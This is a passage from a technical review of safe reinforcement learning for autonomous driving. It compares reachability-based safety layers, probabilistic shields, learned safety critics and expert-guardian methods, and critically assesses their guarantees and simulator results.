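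A second version of the method needs no Lipschitz constant. It checks the four corners of each box and accepts the box if all four are safe. This is valid if *w* is convex, because a convex function on a box is highest at a corner. In traffic, *w* need not be convex. A car heading for an obstacle may be safe if it swerves left or right but crash if it steers in between, and checking only the two extremes would miss the crash. Small boxes make such a miss less likely but don't exclude it, so when *w* isn't convex, only the Lipschitz version gives a strict guarantee. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that their driving experiment meets the conditions only roughly, and conjecture that the result can be extended.

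### Moving unsafe actions into safe boxes

If the policy's proposed action falls in a safe box, the layer doesn't change it. If not, the layer moves it to the same relative position in the nearest safe box. Ordinary projection would instead move every rejected proposal to the nearest point on the edge of the safe set. The learning algorithm needs the probability density of the action the car takes, and that density doesn't exist for actions projected onto an infinitely thin edge.

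Shifting whole boxes keeps the density easy to calculate. If the policy has a density of 0.3 at a point in a safe box, and two unsafe boxes of the same size map to that box with densities of 0.1 and 0.05 at the corresponding points, the final density there is their sum, 0.45. The layer thus becomes the last stage of the policy, and training adjusts the network through it. There is also no need to choose whether to credit the reward to the proposed action or its replacement, because the algorithm can calculate the executed action's probability density. However, two nearly identical proposals on either side of a box's edge can end up far apart, which may make training harder.

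Geiger and Straehle also describe a variant that distributes rejected proposals over the safe boxes in proportion to the probability the policy already gives each box. As the boxes get smaller, this approaches masking, with the policy's probabilities rescaled over the safe set. The variant works for continuous actions, for which Krasowski and colleagues knew of no efficient general method, but only if the actions have few dimensions. A grid with ten divisions per dimension has 100 boxes for a car's two accelerations and a million for a machine with six controls.

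Sometimes no box passes in full, even though some individual actions are safe. The car then follows the fallback manoeuvre stored at the previous step, as in Wang and Althoff's layer, so a car that starts with one safe action stays safe for all *T* steps. The method can extend the guarantee beyond step *T*, but only with an end condition such as Wang and Althoff's invariably safe set.

### Adding the layer during training or afterwards

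Engineers could save much computation by training an ordinary imitator and adding the safety layer only at deployment. The car would be just as safe, because the guarantee comes from the layer. However, Geiger and Straehle prove that the car may drive much less like the human it learned from than if it had been trained with the layer.

Their theorem measures imitation error as the difference in total cost between the imitator and the human over *T* steps, using the unknown cost function that the human is assumed to minimise. It supposes that training has brought the imitator's mix of states and actions within a distance ε of the human's. With the layer present in training, the error is at most

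2ε*T* · *c*

where *c* is the highest possible cost of one step. If the layer comes afterwards, there are environments in which the error is at least a fixed multiple of

min(ε*T*², *T*) · *c*

so it can grow with the square of the horizon until it reaches the point where the imitator is wrong nearly all the time.

The proof uses an example in which a human driver follows another car at a constant distance. The imitator copies this but, with a small probability δ at each step, accelerates by mistake. Without the layer, it would get dangerously close and then drop back, which it has learned to do. With the layer, which blocks the dangerous state, the only safe action left is to move onto the side strip. The imitator was never there in training and has not learned how to get back, so it stays there.

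With δ = 0.001, the imitator without a layer spends an average of 0.3 steps out of 100 away from the human's position, and 0.6 out of 200. With the layer attached after training, the averages are 4.9 and 18.8. Doubling the horizon therefore doubles the error without the layer and nearly quadruples it with the layer. An imitator trained with the layer could have learned to avoid the mistake that leads to the side strip, or to return from it.

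The quadratic result applies to the worst environments. There is also an upper limit of (4ε/ν)*T*² · *c*, where ν is the probability of the rarest state that the human visits, but ν is tiny when there are many states, which makes the limit too high to be of much use for real traffic. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, and a human who always drives safely by the layer's standards. The linear result holds only if training with the layer brings the policy close to the human's behavior, and Geiger and Straehle warn that the added complexity can make GAIL's unstable training even less stable.

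### Results on recorded motorway traffic

Geiger and Straehle tested the method on highD, a collection of vehicle trajectories recorded by drones above German motorways. They took about 1,500 trajectories of roughly 20 seconds from one straight section and kept 300 for testing. In each test the imitator replaced one recorded car. They ran every method with a Gaussian policy network, which draws actions from a bell curve, and with a normalizing flow, which can also represent several distinct options. The table gives the results in that order. The distances are between the imitator's position and the human's over four seconds, so lower is better.

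| Method | Average distance | Final distance | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.47 / 0.44 | 1.32 / 1.22 | 13% / 11% |
| GAIL with a crash penalty | 0.48 / 0.53 | 1.35 / 1.50 | 22% / 11% |
| Layer added after training | 0.60 / 0.59 | 1.78 / 1.72 | 0% / 0% |
| Layer in training, Lipschitz version | 0.60 / 0.57 | 1.77 / 1.68 | 0% / 0% |
| Layer in training, corner version | 0.59 / 0.58 | 1.70 / 1.69 | 0% / 0% |

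All versions with the layer avoided crashes, but they followed the human about a quarter to a third less closely than plain GAIL did. The crash penalty didn't help, and Geiger and Straehle think the small amount of data may be why.

The design of the test limits what the zero crash counts show. Geiger and Straehle removed every vehicle from the scene once it was behind the imitator, reasoning that a car is not to blame for being hit from behind. They also discarded scenes that started in a state that was unsafe by the worst-case standard. These filters applied to all methods, so the comparison is fair, but the test could not detect crashes caused by the imitator braking in front of another car. The recorded vehicles also didn't react to the imitator. Even if all 300 test trajectories passed the filters, the absence of crashes would only show that the crash rate is below about 1%, by the 3/*n*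 rule. The proof is stronger evidence than the test, as long as the other drivers stay within the assumed limits.

Training with the layer was only slightly better than adding it afterwards. It improved the average distance by at most 0.02 and the final distance by 0.01 to 0.08. Geiger and Straehle call the gap "rather narrow" and see it only as a hint in favour of the theorem. Four seconds may be too short to show a difference that grows with the horizon, and a straight motorway has few side strips to get stuck on. On this evidence, a team with a limited budget could reasonably train without the layer and add it later, though I would not extend that to long urban drives.

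Computing one safe action set took about 1.5 seconds on a standard processor, nearly four times the interval at which Wang and Althoff's car was meant to replan. Geiger and Straehle expect parallel code to reduce this time substantially. They were able to simplify the problem by treating the other vehicles' motion along the road separately from their motion across it.

### Scoring actions by their probability of success

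Worst-case reasoning rules out an action if any permitted behaviour by other road users, however improbable, could make it end in a crash. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, instead accept a small risk. Their car must turn left at a junction without traffic lights, past another car and a pedestrian, and chooses among hard braking, moderate braking, constant speed and acceleration.

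A *Markov decision process* models the junction by giving the probability of every next state for each state and action. A *model checker*, a program that tests a model against a formal requirement, then computes a score for each action: the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal without a collision after taking it. The program starts by giving the goal states a score of 1 and all others 0. It then repeatedly replaces each action's score with the average score of the states it may lead to, assuming that the car takes the best action from there on, until the scores converge. The car may take any action that scores above a threshold, here 0.9999. If none does, it takes the one with the highest score.

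Reinforcement learning then chooses only among the permitted actions, so the reward no longer has to balance speed against safety. That balance had proved difficult. When Bouton and colleagues trained an ordinary policy with a collision penalty of 5 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the car never left its starting position.

Each policy was simulated 10,000 times. With both a car and a pedestrian present, the ordinary learned policy collided in 0.96% of runs and a hand-written set of rules in 3.62%. The restricted policy had no collisions and took 28 time steps to cross, compared with 22 for the ordinary policy and 42 for the rules. A policy that picked permitted actions at random also had no collisions, but it took 87 steps. This is good evidence that the safety comes from the set of permitted actions, not from what the policy has learned, so it holds from the first step of training.

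Bouton and colleagues caution that more simulations might produce collisions, because the threshold allows some risk of them. Running 10,000 simulations without a collision only rules out rates above about 0.03%, which is three times the risk that the threshold suggests. The simulated road users also followed the same model that the checker used, so the test doesn't show what happens if that model is wrong. In the model, the other car follows simple priority rules with a little random acceleration, and the restricted car always has information about which way the other car will turn.

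The checker also needs a finite number of states. Bouton and colleagues rounded positions to 2 metres and vehicle speeds to 2 m/s, and interpolated between grid points. Unlike the Lipschitz method, interpolation doesn't guarantee that the result errs on the safe side, although a stricter threshold can compensate if the size of the error is known. The rounding left 204 states for the car itself, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian, or about 23 million combinations. To avoid solving for every combination, they solved the problem separately for the other car and the pedestrian, and permitted only actions that passed both checks.

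A follow-up, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019), solves the full problem with 23 million states. It handles busier junctions by splitting them into groups of one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle, and giving each action the lowest score it gets in any group. It also adds sensor noise and road users hidden behind buildings, and uses five neural networks to estimate their positions. The restricted policies again had no collisions in 10,000 simulations.

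However, the guarantee doesn't hold for these extensions. The model checker assumes perfect observation. Taking the lowest score also gives an upper bound on safety, where a guarantee needs a lower bound, because the chance of avoiding everyone is at most the chance of avoiding the most dangerous group, and usually lower. Ten cars that each pose a risk of 0.01% could together pose a risk of nearly 0.1%, and the manoeuvre that best avoids one car may lead into another.

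### Small risks add up

Even with a perfect model and one other car, a threshold on each action doesn't limit the risk of the whole drive. Each action is scored as if the car will drive as safely as possible afterwards, but at the next step the car may choose another slightly risky action. For example, if following too closely for one time step carries a crash risk of 0.005%, and the car could drop back at any time without risk, the action scores 0.99995 and passes. A policy that chooses it 100 times in a row has a crash risk of about 0.5%, fifty times the 0.01% that the threshold appears to permit. Bouton and colleagues wrote that the trained policy is guaranteed to meet the requirement at the chosen level, but that is true of the safest policy and not of every policy that stays within the set.

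*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) analyses a closely related safety layer, or "shield", which blocks actions that are riskier than the safest one by more than a chosen factor. The paper shows that, for the same reason, this design guarantees no particular level of safety.

They also proved that no layer of this kind can always keep the risk within the limit and also leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose that a car is equally likely to arrive at either of two junctions. At each, it can cross safely or in a way that certainly causes a crash, and the permitted risk is an unrealistic 50%. A policy that crosses dangerously at only one of the junctions is within the limit, but a policy that does so at both is not. A layer at the first junction receives the dangerous proposal but has no information about what the policy would have done at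 the second. If it blocks the action, it interferes with a policy that crosses dangerously only there, even though that policy is within the limit. If it permits the action at both junctions, a policy that crosses dangerously at both has a 100% risk of crashing. With a permitted risk of zero the conflict disappears, because each dangerous action is then unacceptable by itself.

For practical use, Heck and colleagues propose a layer that starts with only the safest actions and gradually permits others, as long as the worst policy it would then allow stays within the risk limit. In a simulated drone delivery task with a permitted risk of 20%, blocking all risk left the drone 21% of its choices. A layer that evaluated each action separately permitted every choice and let the risk reach 24%. The new layer, built from recorded choices, permitted 66% of choices and kept the risk at 20%. It answered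 more than 1,500 queries a second, though on models of at most 87,000 states, far fewer than in the junction study.

Another solution is to give the car a *risk budget* and require the policy to allocate it in advance among the possible outcomes. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds such safety information to the state and guarantees safety in both training and use for finite models whose safety-relevant dynamics are known. If the budget is 1% and an action is equally likely to lead to a clear or a crowded road, the policy might assign 0% to the clear road and 2% to the crowded one, which still averages 1%. At the two junctions, the policy would have to assign the whole budget to one of them before knowing which one the car will reach. This gives the layer the information it lacked in Heck and colleagues' example.

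### When nobody knows the probabilities

These guarantees depend on transition probabilities that are unknown for real traffic, and treating estimates from data as exact is risky. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) calculate a confidence interval for each probability and apply the risk budget to the worst values within the intervals. With a chosen confidence, such as 95%, all the true values lie within their intervals, in which case the total risk stays within the limit during and after training.

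In experiments on media streaming and two small grid games, layers built from plain estimates often missed the required level of safety when data were limited. The interval method met that level but earned lower rewards until the intervals narrowed. With very few samples, it sometimes couldn't produce a layer.

Data alone can't show that an event is impossible. If no driver runs a red light in a thousand observations, the probability of it happening could still be as high as about 0.3%. The method therefore requires advance knowledge of which transitions can happen, or of the smallest probability of any possible transition. It also samples every combination of state and action. With 1,000 samples each, the 23 million states and four actions of the junction model would require about 94 billion samples. A simulator might supply them, but the guarantee would then apply only to the simulator.

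Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probabilities while the learner explores and recompute the layer as the estimates improve. They list the timing of these updates as an open challenge. Heck and colleagues found that their own method can safely permit new actions between drives, but that permitting them during a drive can let unsafe policies through, even if each version of the layer is safe by itself.

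Other methods replace the full model with a learned safety critic, a network that predicts the future safety cost of an action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a critic to estimate whether an entire manoeuvre will end safely. On navigation tasks in the LogiCity environment, training was considerably safer than with a layer that judges single steps, and the policy performed just as well.

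ProSh, by Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, combines a critic with a risk budget and still proves a bound. If the critic's error is never more than Δ, the expected total cost exceeds the budget by at most

2Δ/(1 − γ)

where γ is now the discount factor, which gives later costs slightly less weight. At γ = 0.99, this is 200 times the critic's error. If a crash costs 1 and the designer can tolerate an excess of one percentage point, the critic must be accurate to within 0.00005.

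ProSh did well on six simulated robot tasks, none of which involved road traffic. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training on two running tasks, and after a few steps on two circling tasks. On the two hazard-avoidance tasks, its average cost was mostly below the limit, but some runs exceeded it. The bound is hard to use as a guarantee because Δ is the largest error over all states and actions. Nobody can measure that maximum for a neural network, and the error is likely to be largest in dangerous situations, which a well-protected learner rarely encounters.

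## Simulator experiments in which the safe action set is learned from data

Most work on learned safe sets for driving has no proven bound like ProSh's. Researchers train the critic, let the policy drive in a simulator and count collisions. This approach is attractive in practice because training a critic requires no assumed limits on other road users' behavior, only records of what happened and a numerical score for how bad it was.

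### Training a safety critic

A safety critic takes a state *s* and an action *a* and outputs an estimate of the safety cost still to come:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of *c*₀ + γ*c*₁ + γ²*c*₂ + …

Here *c*ₖ is the cost *k* steps later and γ is the discount factor. Training uses stored steps of driving, each with a state, an action, the cost *c* that followed and the next state *s*′. For each one, the algorithm moves the critic's output towards

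*c* + γ · *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *a*′ is the action that the current policy would choose in *s*′. Suppose that a crash costs 1 and ends the drive, and that γ is 0.99. The last action before a crash then has a target of 1. Once the critic's output is close to that, the action before it gets a target of 0.99, the one before that 0.98, and so on. The warning spreads backwards from the crash, so an action taken ten steps before an unavoidable collision ends up at about 0.9.

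The designer picks a threshold *d*, and the approximate safe action set contains every action with *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *d*. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) set the threshold to 0.05 for a car crossing a junction. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses 0.2. These thresholds aren't comparable, because each depends on how its designers defined cost. If a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, a threshold of 0.05 permits actions with up to roughly a 5% chance of a crash.

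Leng and colleagues use a different cost, which gives an earlier signal. Their algorithm extrapolates the motion of all vehicles for a short time, draws a slightly enlarged rectangle around each, and adds cost wherever the car's rectangle overlaps another, adding more at higher speed. It then divides the total by the number of other vehicles, which is odd for a measure of danger because a vehicle on a collision course counts a tenth as much when there are ten other vehicles as when it is the only one.

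A set defined this way differs from the true safe action set in two ways. First, the critic estimates the cost of an action assuming the *current policy* drives afterwards, rather than assuming the car then drives as safely as it can. A half-trained policy may handle the next few seconds so badly that a safe action's estimated cost exceeds the threshold. Second, the critic estimates an average over what other drivers might do, not the worst case. The set can therefore contain unsafe actions, so it isn't an inner approximation of the true set.

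*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) comes closer to the definition. Instead of a sum of costs, its critic estimates the smallest safety margin the car would have if a separate "safe actor" drove from then on. On a race track, the safe actor's best strategy is roughly to brake and steer towards the centre. The safe actor takes over when the critic's output for a proposed action falls below a threshold.

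### One correction under a linear cost model

Instead of handing over control, a safety layer can alter the risky action. An early version came from Dalal and colleagues in 2018, in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. As Wang, Wang and Cheng (2023), in their survey *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, a layer on top of the policy network moves the action into a safe set by a linear mapping. In such a model, the predicted cost is

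*c*₀ + *g* · *a*

where *g* lists how much each component of the action adds to the cost. If the prediction exceeds the limit *d*, the smallest change that brings it down to *d* is

*a*_new = *a* − *g* · (*c*₀ + *g* · *a* − *d*)/|*g*|²

The correction runs along *g* because the cost falls fastest in that direction.

For example, a policy might output an acceleration of 1 m/s² forwards and 1.25 m/s² to the left, where another vehicle is driving. The predicted cost is 0.01 with no acceleration, plus 0.03 for each m/s² forwards and 0.04 for each m/s² to the left. The total for this action is 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.09, which is 0.04 over a limit of 0.05. Since |*g*|² = 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.0025, the factor in front of *g* is 0.04/0.0025 = 16. The layer subtracts 16 × 0.03 = 0.48 from the forward acceleration and 16 × 0.04 = 0.64 from the leftward one. The car then accelerates at 0.52 m/s² forwards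 and 0.61 m/s² to the left, which brings the predicted cost down to the limit of 0.05.

If moving left adds 0.07 per m/s² instead of 0.04, the corrected action comes to about 0.068, which is still outside the limit. The layer can't detect this kind of error because it predicts 0.05. Wang and colleagues list two weaknesses of the method. A linear model may describe complicated surroundings poorly, as in this example, and the method assumes that changing the action in a single step is enough to keep the system safe. A car that is already too close to a stationary lorry to stop has no safe action left.

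### Repeated corrections with a neural network

A neural critic is not linear, but its slope at any particular action is easy to compute. Leng and colleagues therefore take many small steps and recompute the slope after each one. They start from a proposal *a*₀ and reduce

½|*a* − *a*₀|² + λ · max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *d*)

The first term keeps the action close to the proposal, and the second penalises predicted cost above the threshold. Each step changes the largest component of the action by 0.02. The process stops when the predicted cost is within the threshold, or after 50 steps.

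In the linear example, each step would lower the two accelerations by 0.015 and 0.02 m/s² and the cost by 0.00125. After 32 steps, the action would match the one from the formula, but only if the penalty weight λ is at least 16. With λ = 10, the pull back towards the proposal balances the penalty before the action reaches the safe set. The action settles near 0.7 m/s² forwards and 0.85 m/s² to the left, with a predicted cost of 0.065, even though the model is exactly right. The 2026 framework lists a variant without the pull towards the proposal, which avoids this problem.

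The correction is also limited to 50 steps, which together can change no component of the action by more than 1. If the network's outputs run from −1 to 1, as is usual for this kind of algorithm, that is enough to turn full acceleration into none, but not into full braking. Leng and colleagues note that an action far from the safe region may need hundreds of steps and still not reach it. They reduce the problem by training the policy with a Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable penalty weight used in constrained reinforcement learning, so that most proposed actions start near the safe region. If the steps run out before the action is safe, the car takes the last action anyway. It has no fallback manoeuvre, whereas Wang and Althoff's car would follow a stored, verified plan.

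Corrected actions can also be used for training, as in *Autonomous Driving Based on Approximate Safe Action* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). According to Leng and colleagues, the method modifies the actions the learner tries during exploration so that they are approximately safe, then uses them to train a safe policy. The policy is therefore trained to propose safer actions itself, unlike one whose dangerous actions a separate layer replaces without using the corrections in training. But the policy also learns any error in the approximation, and later checks on the training method will not find it.

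### What the correction added at a simulated junction

Leng and colleagues tested their method in Highway-Env, an open-source driving simulator. The car had to turn left, go straight or turn right at a junction without traffic lights. Each drive started with ten other vehicles, which predicted positions two seconds ahead and gave way according to priority rules. Each algorithm trained for 10,000 drives and then completed 500 test drives per manoeuvre. The paper's text reports five training runs per algorithm, but the captions of its training curves report three.

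The table shows the percentage of test drives that ended in a collision or off the road. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that also encourages the policy to vary its actions. "Attention" is a part of the network that weights nearby vehicles by their relevance, regardless of their number or order.

| Method | Left turn | Straight on | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
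| Constrained Policy Optimization | 38.4 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| SAC | 20.4 | 14.6 | 12.6 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 17.4 | 11.6 | 8.8 |
| SAC with safety critic and correction | 13.2 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| SAC with attention only | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| SAC with all of these | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The full method had far fewer crashes than the established algorithms, but those algorithms lacked attention. Attention alone cut crashes in left turns from 20.4% to 4.8%, while the safety critic and correction without attention cut them only to 13.2%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from a network that represents the scene better, not from the learned safe set.

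Adding the safety components to a model that already had attention made right turns clearly safer. In left turns, the hardest of the three, the drop from 4.8% to 2.8% is about the size of the spread between runs, which was ±1.2 and ±1.7 points. Leng and colleagues argue that attention and the safety components help each other, because a critic with a better representation of the scene assesses risk more accurately, so corrected actions are more likely to be safe. The results fit this explanation, which also implies that the safe set can be no better than the network's representation of the traffic.

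With the full method, the car still crashed in about 14 of 500 left turns, even though the other drivers were programmed to give way and there were no pedestrians or cyclists. The method hardly slowed the car, which failed to finish within 25 seconds in 1.4% of left turns and in none of the other maneuvers. The reachability check slowed the car much more at the junctions in Aachen.

### Adding a limit on the next few steps

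Hu and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that limits on expected cost leave unsafe states too probable. They kept such a limit but added a short-term constraint. A second network, the validation network, receives a sequence of five steps and should output zero or less if all the states are safe and a positive number otherwise. Each constraint has its own Lagrange multiplier.

Hu and colleagues write that their method ensures safety in both training and deployment, but the validation network is only a soft constraint, because it adds a penalty to the policy's training objective and never blocks an action. The printed training rule also fails to penalise a network that outputs zero for every sequence, because it penalises only positive outputs for safe sequences and negative outputs for unsafe ones.

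The policy was trained in the MetaDrive simulator on 20 randomly generated road maps and tested on 20 others, in ten groups of 20 drives. The car reached its destination in 91% of drives, compared with 71% for ordinary PPO and 63% for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Collisions and departures from the lane averaged 1.31 per drive, compared with 15.25 for ordinary PPO and 2.56 for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier.

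These figures can't be converted into collision rates, and a drive can count as a "success" even if the car crashes. In a separate test at intersections, all 50 drives reached their destination, but the average cost was 0.64 per drive, so the car must have collided or left its lane in some of them. The best competing method had a lower cost at both intersections and roundabouts, but reached its destination less often.

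The same comparison included two methods that override actions while the car drives. The average cost was 12.91 with a safety layer and 14.18 with a separate recovery policy. Both are close to the 15.25 of unconstrained PPO, which varied by about 6 between groups of drives. Hu and colleagues explain that the recovery policy takes over in hazardous states, where it struggles to learn what to do. An override helps only if the new action is better than the one it replaces, and the new action has to work in the situations with the fewest examples.

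### Predicting how other drivers will respond

A critic compresses everything about other drivers into a single number. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, instead train a *world model*, a group of networks that predict the next state and its cost. The prediction has several levels. At level 0, the model predicts from the current state and action alone. At level 1, it also receives the level-0 prediction, and so on, as a rough imitation of drivers who anticipate one another. The risk of an action is then

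0.9 × predicted cost + 0.1 × uncertainty

with both terms scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The uncertainty is high when the networks disagree, which usually happens in situations unlike their training data. Training keeps the average risk below 0.5. Higher uncertainty also shortens how far ahead the model predicts and widens the safety margins around other vehicles.

The uncertainty term is a sensible response to sparse data, but its weight is small. In a completely unfamiliar situation where the predicted cost is 0, the risk is only 0.1, a fifth of the limit. During tests, the method adds random noise to any action that is too risky according to the world model. Unlike a gradient correction, noise by itself is about as likely to make the action worse as better.

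Each algorithm was trained with five random seeds in SUMO, a traffic simulator. On a long route with junctions, a roundabout and a motorway, the new method's final policy collided in 5% of test drives, compared with 24% for SAC, 17% for SAC with a Lagrange multiplier and 12% for the best earlier method. At two consecutive junctions with traffic lights and dense traffic, the new method collided in 3% of drives. A simple hand-written car-following rule also collided in 3% of drives there, but in 32% on the long route. These figures come from the paper's results table, but its text gives collision rates of about 1% or less for the same tests.

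Training on the long route took 2,000 drives and involved an average of 284 collisions, about half as many as with SAC but still far too many for a real car. Removing the reasoning about other drivers raised the collision rate late in training from 6% to 11%. Removing the adaptive safety margins raised it by 3.5 points. Understanding the traffic better helped more than the safety constraint did, as at the simulated junction.

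The method also outperformed ten licensed drivers in emergencies simulated in CARLA, such as a sudden stop by the car ahead. The comparison favours the policy because it receives exact distances and speeds for the six nearest vehicles within 200 metres, while the drivers had three monitors, a steering wheel and pedals.

### A safe set learned from real emergency manoeuvres

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a car that must swerve around a stationary obstacle on a slippery road. To be in a safe state, the car must avoid the obstacle and not start to skid. The violation at a single moment is *h*, which is negative while the car is safe, and *V* is the worst violation still to come if the car drives as well as possible.

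Computing *V* on a grid is impractical with six state variables, so they learned it from recordings. Five professional drivers carried out more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres in a production car. Mirroring and shifting these recordings produced about 4.4 million training examples, and about 35% of the trajectories ended in a collision. For each example, training moves the estimate for the current state and action towards

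(1 − γ) · *h*(current state) + γ · max(*h*(current state), *V*(next state))

Like Geiger and Straehle's worst-case cost, this takes a maximum over time instead of a sum.

When a network estimates "driving as well as possible", it may output an excellent value for an action that nobody tried, because no example contradicts it. Jiang and colleagues therefore fit *V* only to the actions in the recordings, instead of searching over all actions. They give examples that are safer than the current estimate four times the weight of riskier ones, which pulls *V* towards the best recorded behaviour.

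The theory also covers the worst possible disturbance, such as a sudden patch of ice. The training target leaves out this worst case and uses the next state that the drivers experienced. The learned set therefore reflects only the disturbances in the recordings, so the guarantee of exact Hamilton–Jacobi analysis doesn't apply to it.

Jiang and colleagues trained the policy in simulation with a cost that is zero inside the learned safe set and rises outside it. They compared three versions over ten random seeds. None hit the obstacle, though ten runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%. The full method also returned to its lane and reached the target in all ten runs, compared with seven for a version whose cost used only the current violation *h* and nine for one with a simpler update for the Lagrange multiplier. In this test, the learned set helped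 the car recover after swerving, but the test could not show whether it prevents collisions, because no version had any.

Jiang and colleagues then tried the policy in the same model of car on a slippery test track, at about 15 m/s. It passed the obstacle with a peak sideways speed of 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s for a conventional planner and controller. This is encouraging evidence that the policy works outside the simulator, though only for one fixed obstacle. They also report larger safety margins as measured by *V*, but this is weaker evidence because they trained the policy to do well on *V*.

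### Errors where the data are sparse

Training is more likely to correct a learned safe set that permits an unsafe action than one that excludes a safe action. The learner may try the unsafe action and crash, which provides an example that corrects the critic, but it rarely tries excluded actions and so gets little evidence that any of them are safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving With Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation* attributes congestion and slow travel to this kind of caution. It argues that most methods decide conservatively without accounting for how confident they can be in an action, and adds an estimate of that confidence.

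Once training ends, crashes no longer correct the critic, and its average error can be very low while its worst errors remain. Leng and colleagues store 100,000 steps of driving and train on batches of 256. Suppose one kind of dangerous situation, such as a driver ignoring the right of way, occurs once in 10,000 steps. The store then contains about ten examples, and only about one batch in 40 includes any. If the critic's output is too low by 0.5, or ten times the safety threshold, in all of these examples, its average error rises by only 0.00005. A safer policy leaves even fewer dangerous examples in the store.

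Gradient correction can exploit such errors. It searches for an action with a low predicted cost, but the prediction may be low only because the critic is wrong. Leng and colleagues train two critics and use the higher prediction, which helps when their errors differ. But both critics learn from the same stored drives, so they can easily make the same error about something those drives don't contain.

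### The case for doing without an exact traffic model

The argument for learning safe sets from data is that the alternatives need knowledge engineers often lack. Leng and colleagues note that methods which move actions into a safe set usually require accurate dynamics or other prior knowledge, or suit only constraints of a particular form. In their survey, Wang and colleagues say that methods without prior knowledge are easy to extend, but list poor convergence and unstable training as drawbacks. The argument is strongest in cases such as a car about to skid, where tyre behaviour is hard to model but a test driver can record it.

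It is weaker for the behaviour of other drivers, and these methods still rely on models. Leng and colleagues calculate cost by assuming that every other vehicle keeps its speed and rate of turn. Jiang and colleagues define skidding with a tyre model. Neither model has to be exact, because the network also learns from outcomes, but an error in the cost still trains the critic incorrectly. For example, if another vehicle is about to brake but the model assumes it will keep its speed, the step may be recorded as harmless.

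A reachability check also depends on assumptions that may be false, but engineers can test them against recorded traffic. A critic's assumptions are spread across its network's weights, and a low average error on stored drives doesn't show which situations it gets wrong. A learned set is therefore better suited to training a policy that rarely proposes dangerous actions than to serving as the last check before the car acts. A verified layer can still make that check, and it would have to intervene less often.

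## Simulator experiments in which a trained expert takes over

Engineers who already have a policy that drives well can use it to supervise the learner instead of training a safety critic. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced a training method based on this idea, called EGPO. The learner drives, and a *guardian* takes over when something is about to go wrong. The guardian consists of an expert policy and a switch that decides when the expert drives. Some earlier methods ended the drive at the first sign of danger, but in EGPO the expert keeps driving, so the training data include examples of how to get out of trouble.

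### The switch

At each step, the learner proposes an action *a* in state *s*. The expert policy, written *E*, has some randomness in it, which means that it assigns a probability to every possible action. The switch accepts the learner's action if

*E*(*a* | *s*) ≥ η

where the designer picks the threshold η. Otherwise the switch draws an action from the expert's distribution, and the system records an intervention. The accepted actions form an approximate safe action set, but not an inner approximation. The set leaves out safe actions that the expert would rarely choose, and it lets in any unsafe action that the expert chooses often enough.

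For continuous controls such as steering, *E* is a probability density. Suppose steering runs from −1 to 1 and the expert's choices follow a bell curve centred on 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With η = 0.05, the switch accepts any steering value within about 0.30 of the centre. With half the standard deviation, the accepted range shrinks to about 0.16 on either side. The learner's freedom therefore depends on how much the expert's steering varies, even if the road is equally clear.

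The switch measures disagreement with the expert, not danger. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car behind a slow vehicle. The learner proposes to overtake, but a cautious expert would stay behind, so the switch rejects the proposal every time, however much room there is.

### Learning from the expert's actions

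EGPO trains the learner with the SAC algorithm. A critic network estimates the future reward of each action, and the policy network learns to choose actions with high estimates. EGPO stores every driving step, whether the learner or the expert was in control. SAC can learn from both the learner's and the expert's steps because it doesn't require all data to come from the current policy.

The expert's data still cause a problem. When the expert takes over, the car never carries out the learner's proposal, so no stored reward corrects an estimate that is too high. Jiang and colleagues had the same problem with actions missing from their recordings. Peng and colleagues took their remedy from *offline* reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns only from recordings. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method from 2020, adds a term to the critic's training loss. In EGPO, this term applies only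 to states in which the expert drove:

β · (average *Q* of the learner's actions − average *Q* of the expert's actions)

Here *Q* is the critic's estimate of future reward, and β was 3 in the experiments. Training minimises the loss, so it lowers the estimates for what the learner would have done and raises those for what the expert did. For example, if the critic gives the learner's action 12 and the expert's action 10, the term adds 6 to the loss, and training pushes the estimates towards the opposite order. The rest of the loss is the usual penalty for estimates that don't match the observed rewards, which stops the two estimates from drifting apart without limit. The estimates end up somewhat distorted in the expert's favour, which is acceptable if the expert was right, because the policy mainly needs the critic to rank actions correctly. But if the expert blocked a good overtake, the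 critic learns to rank overtaking too low.

### Why interventions need a price

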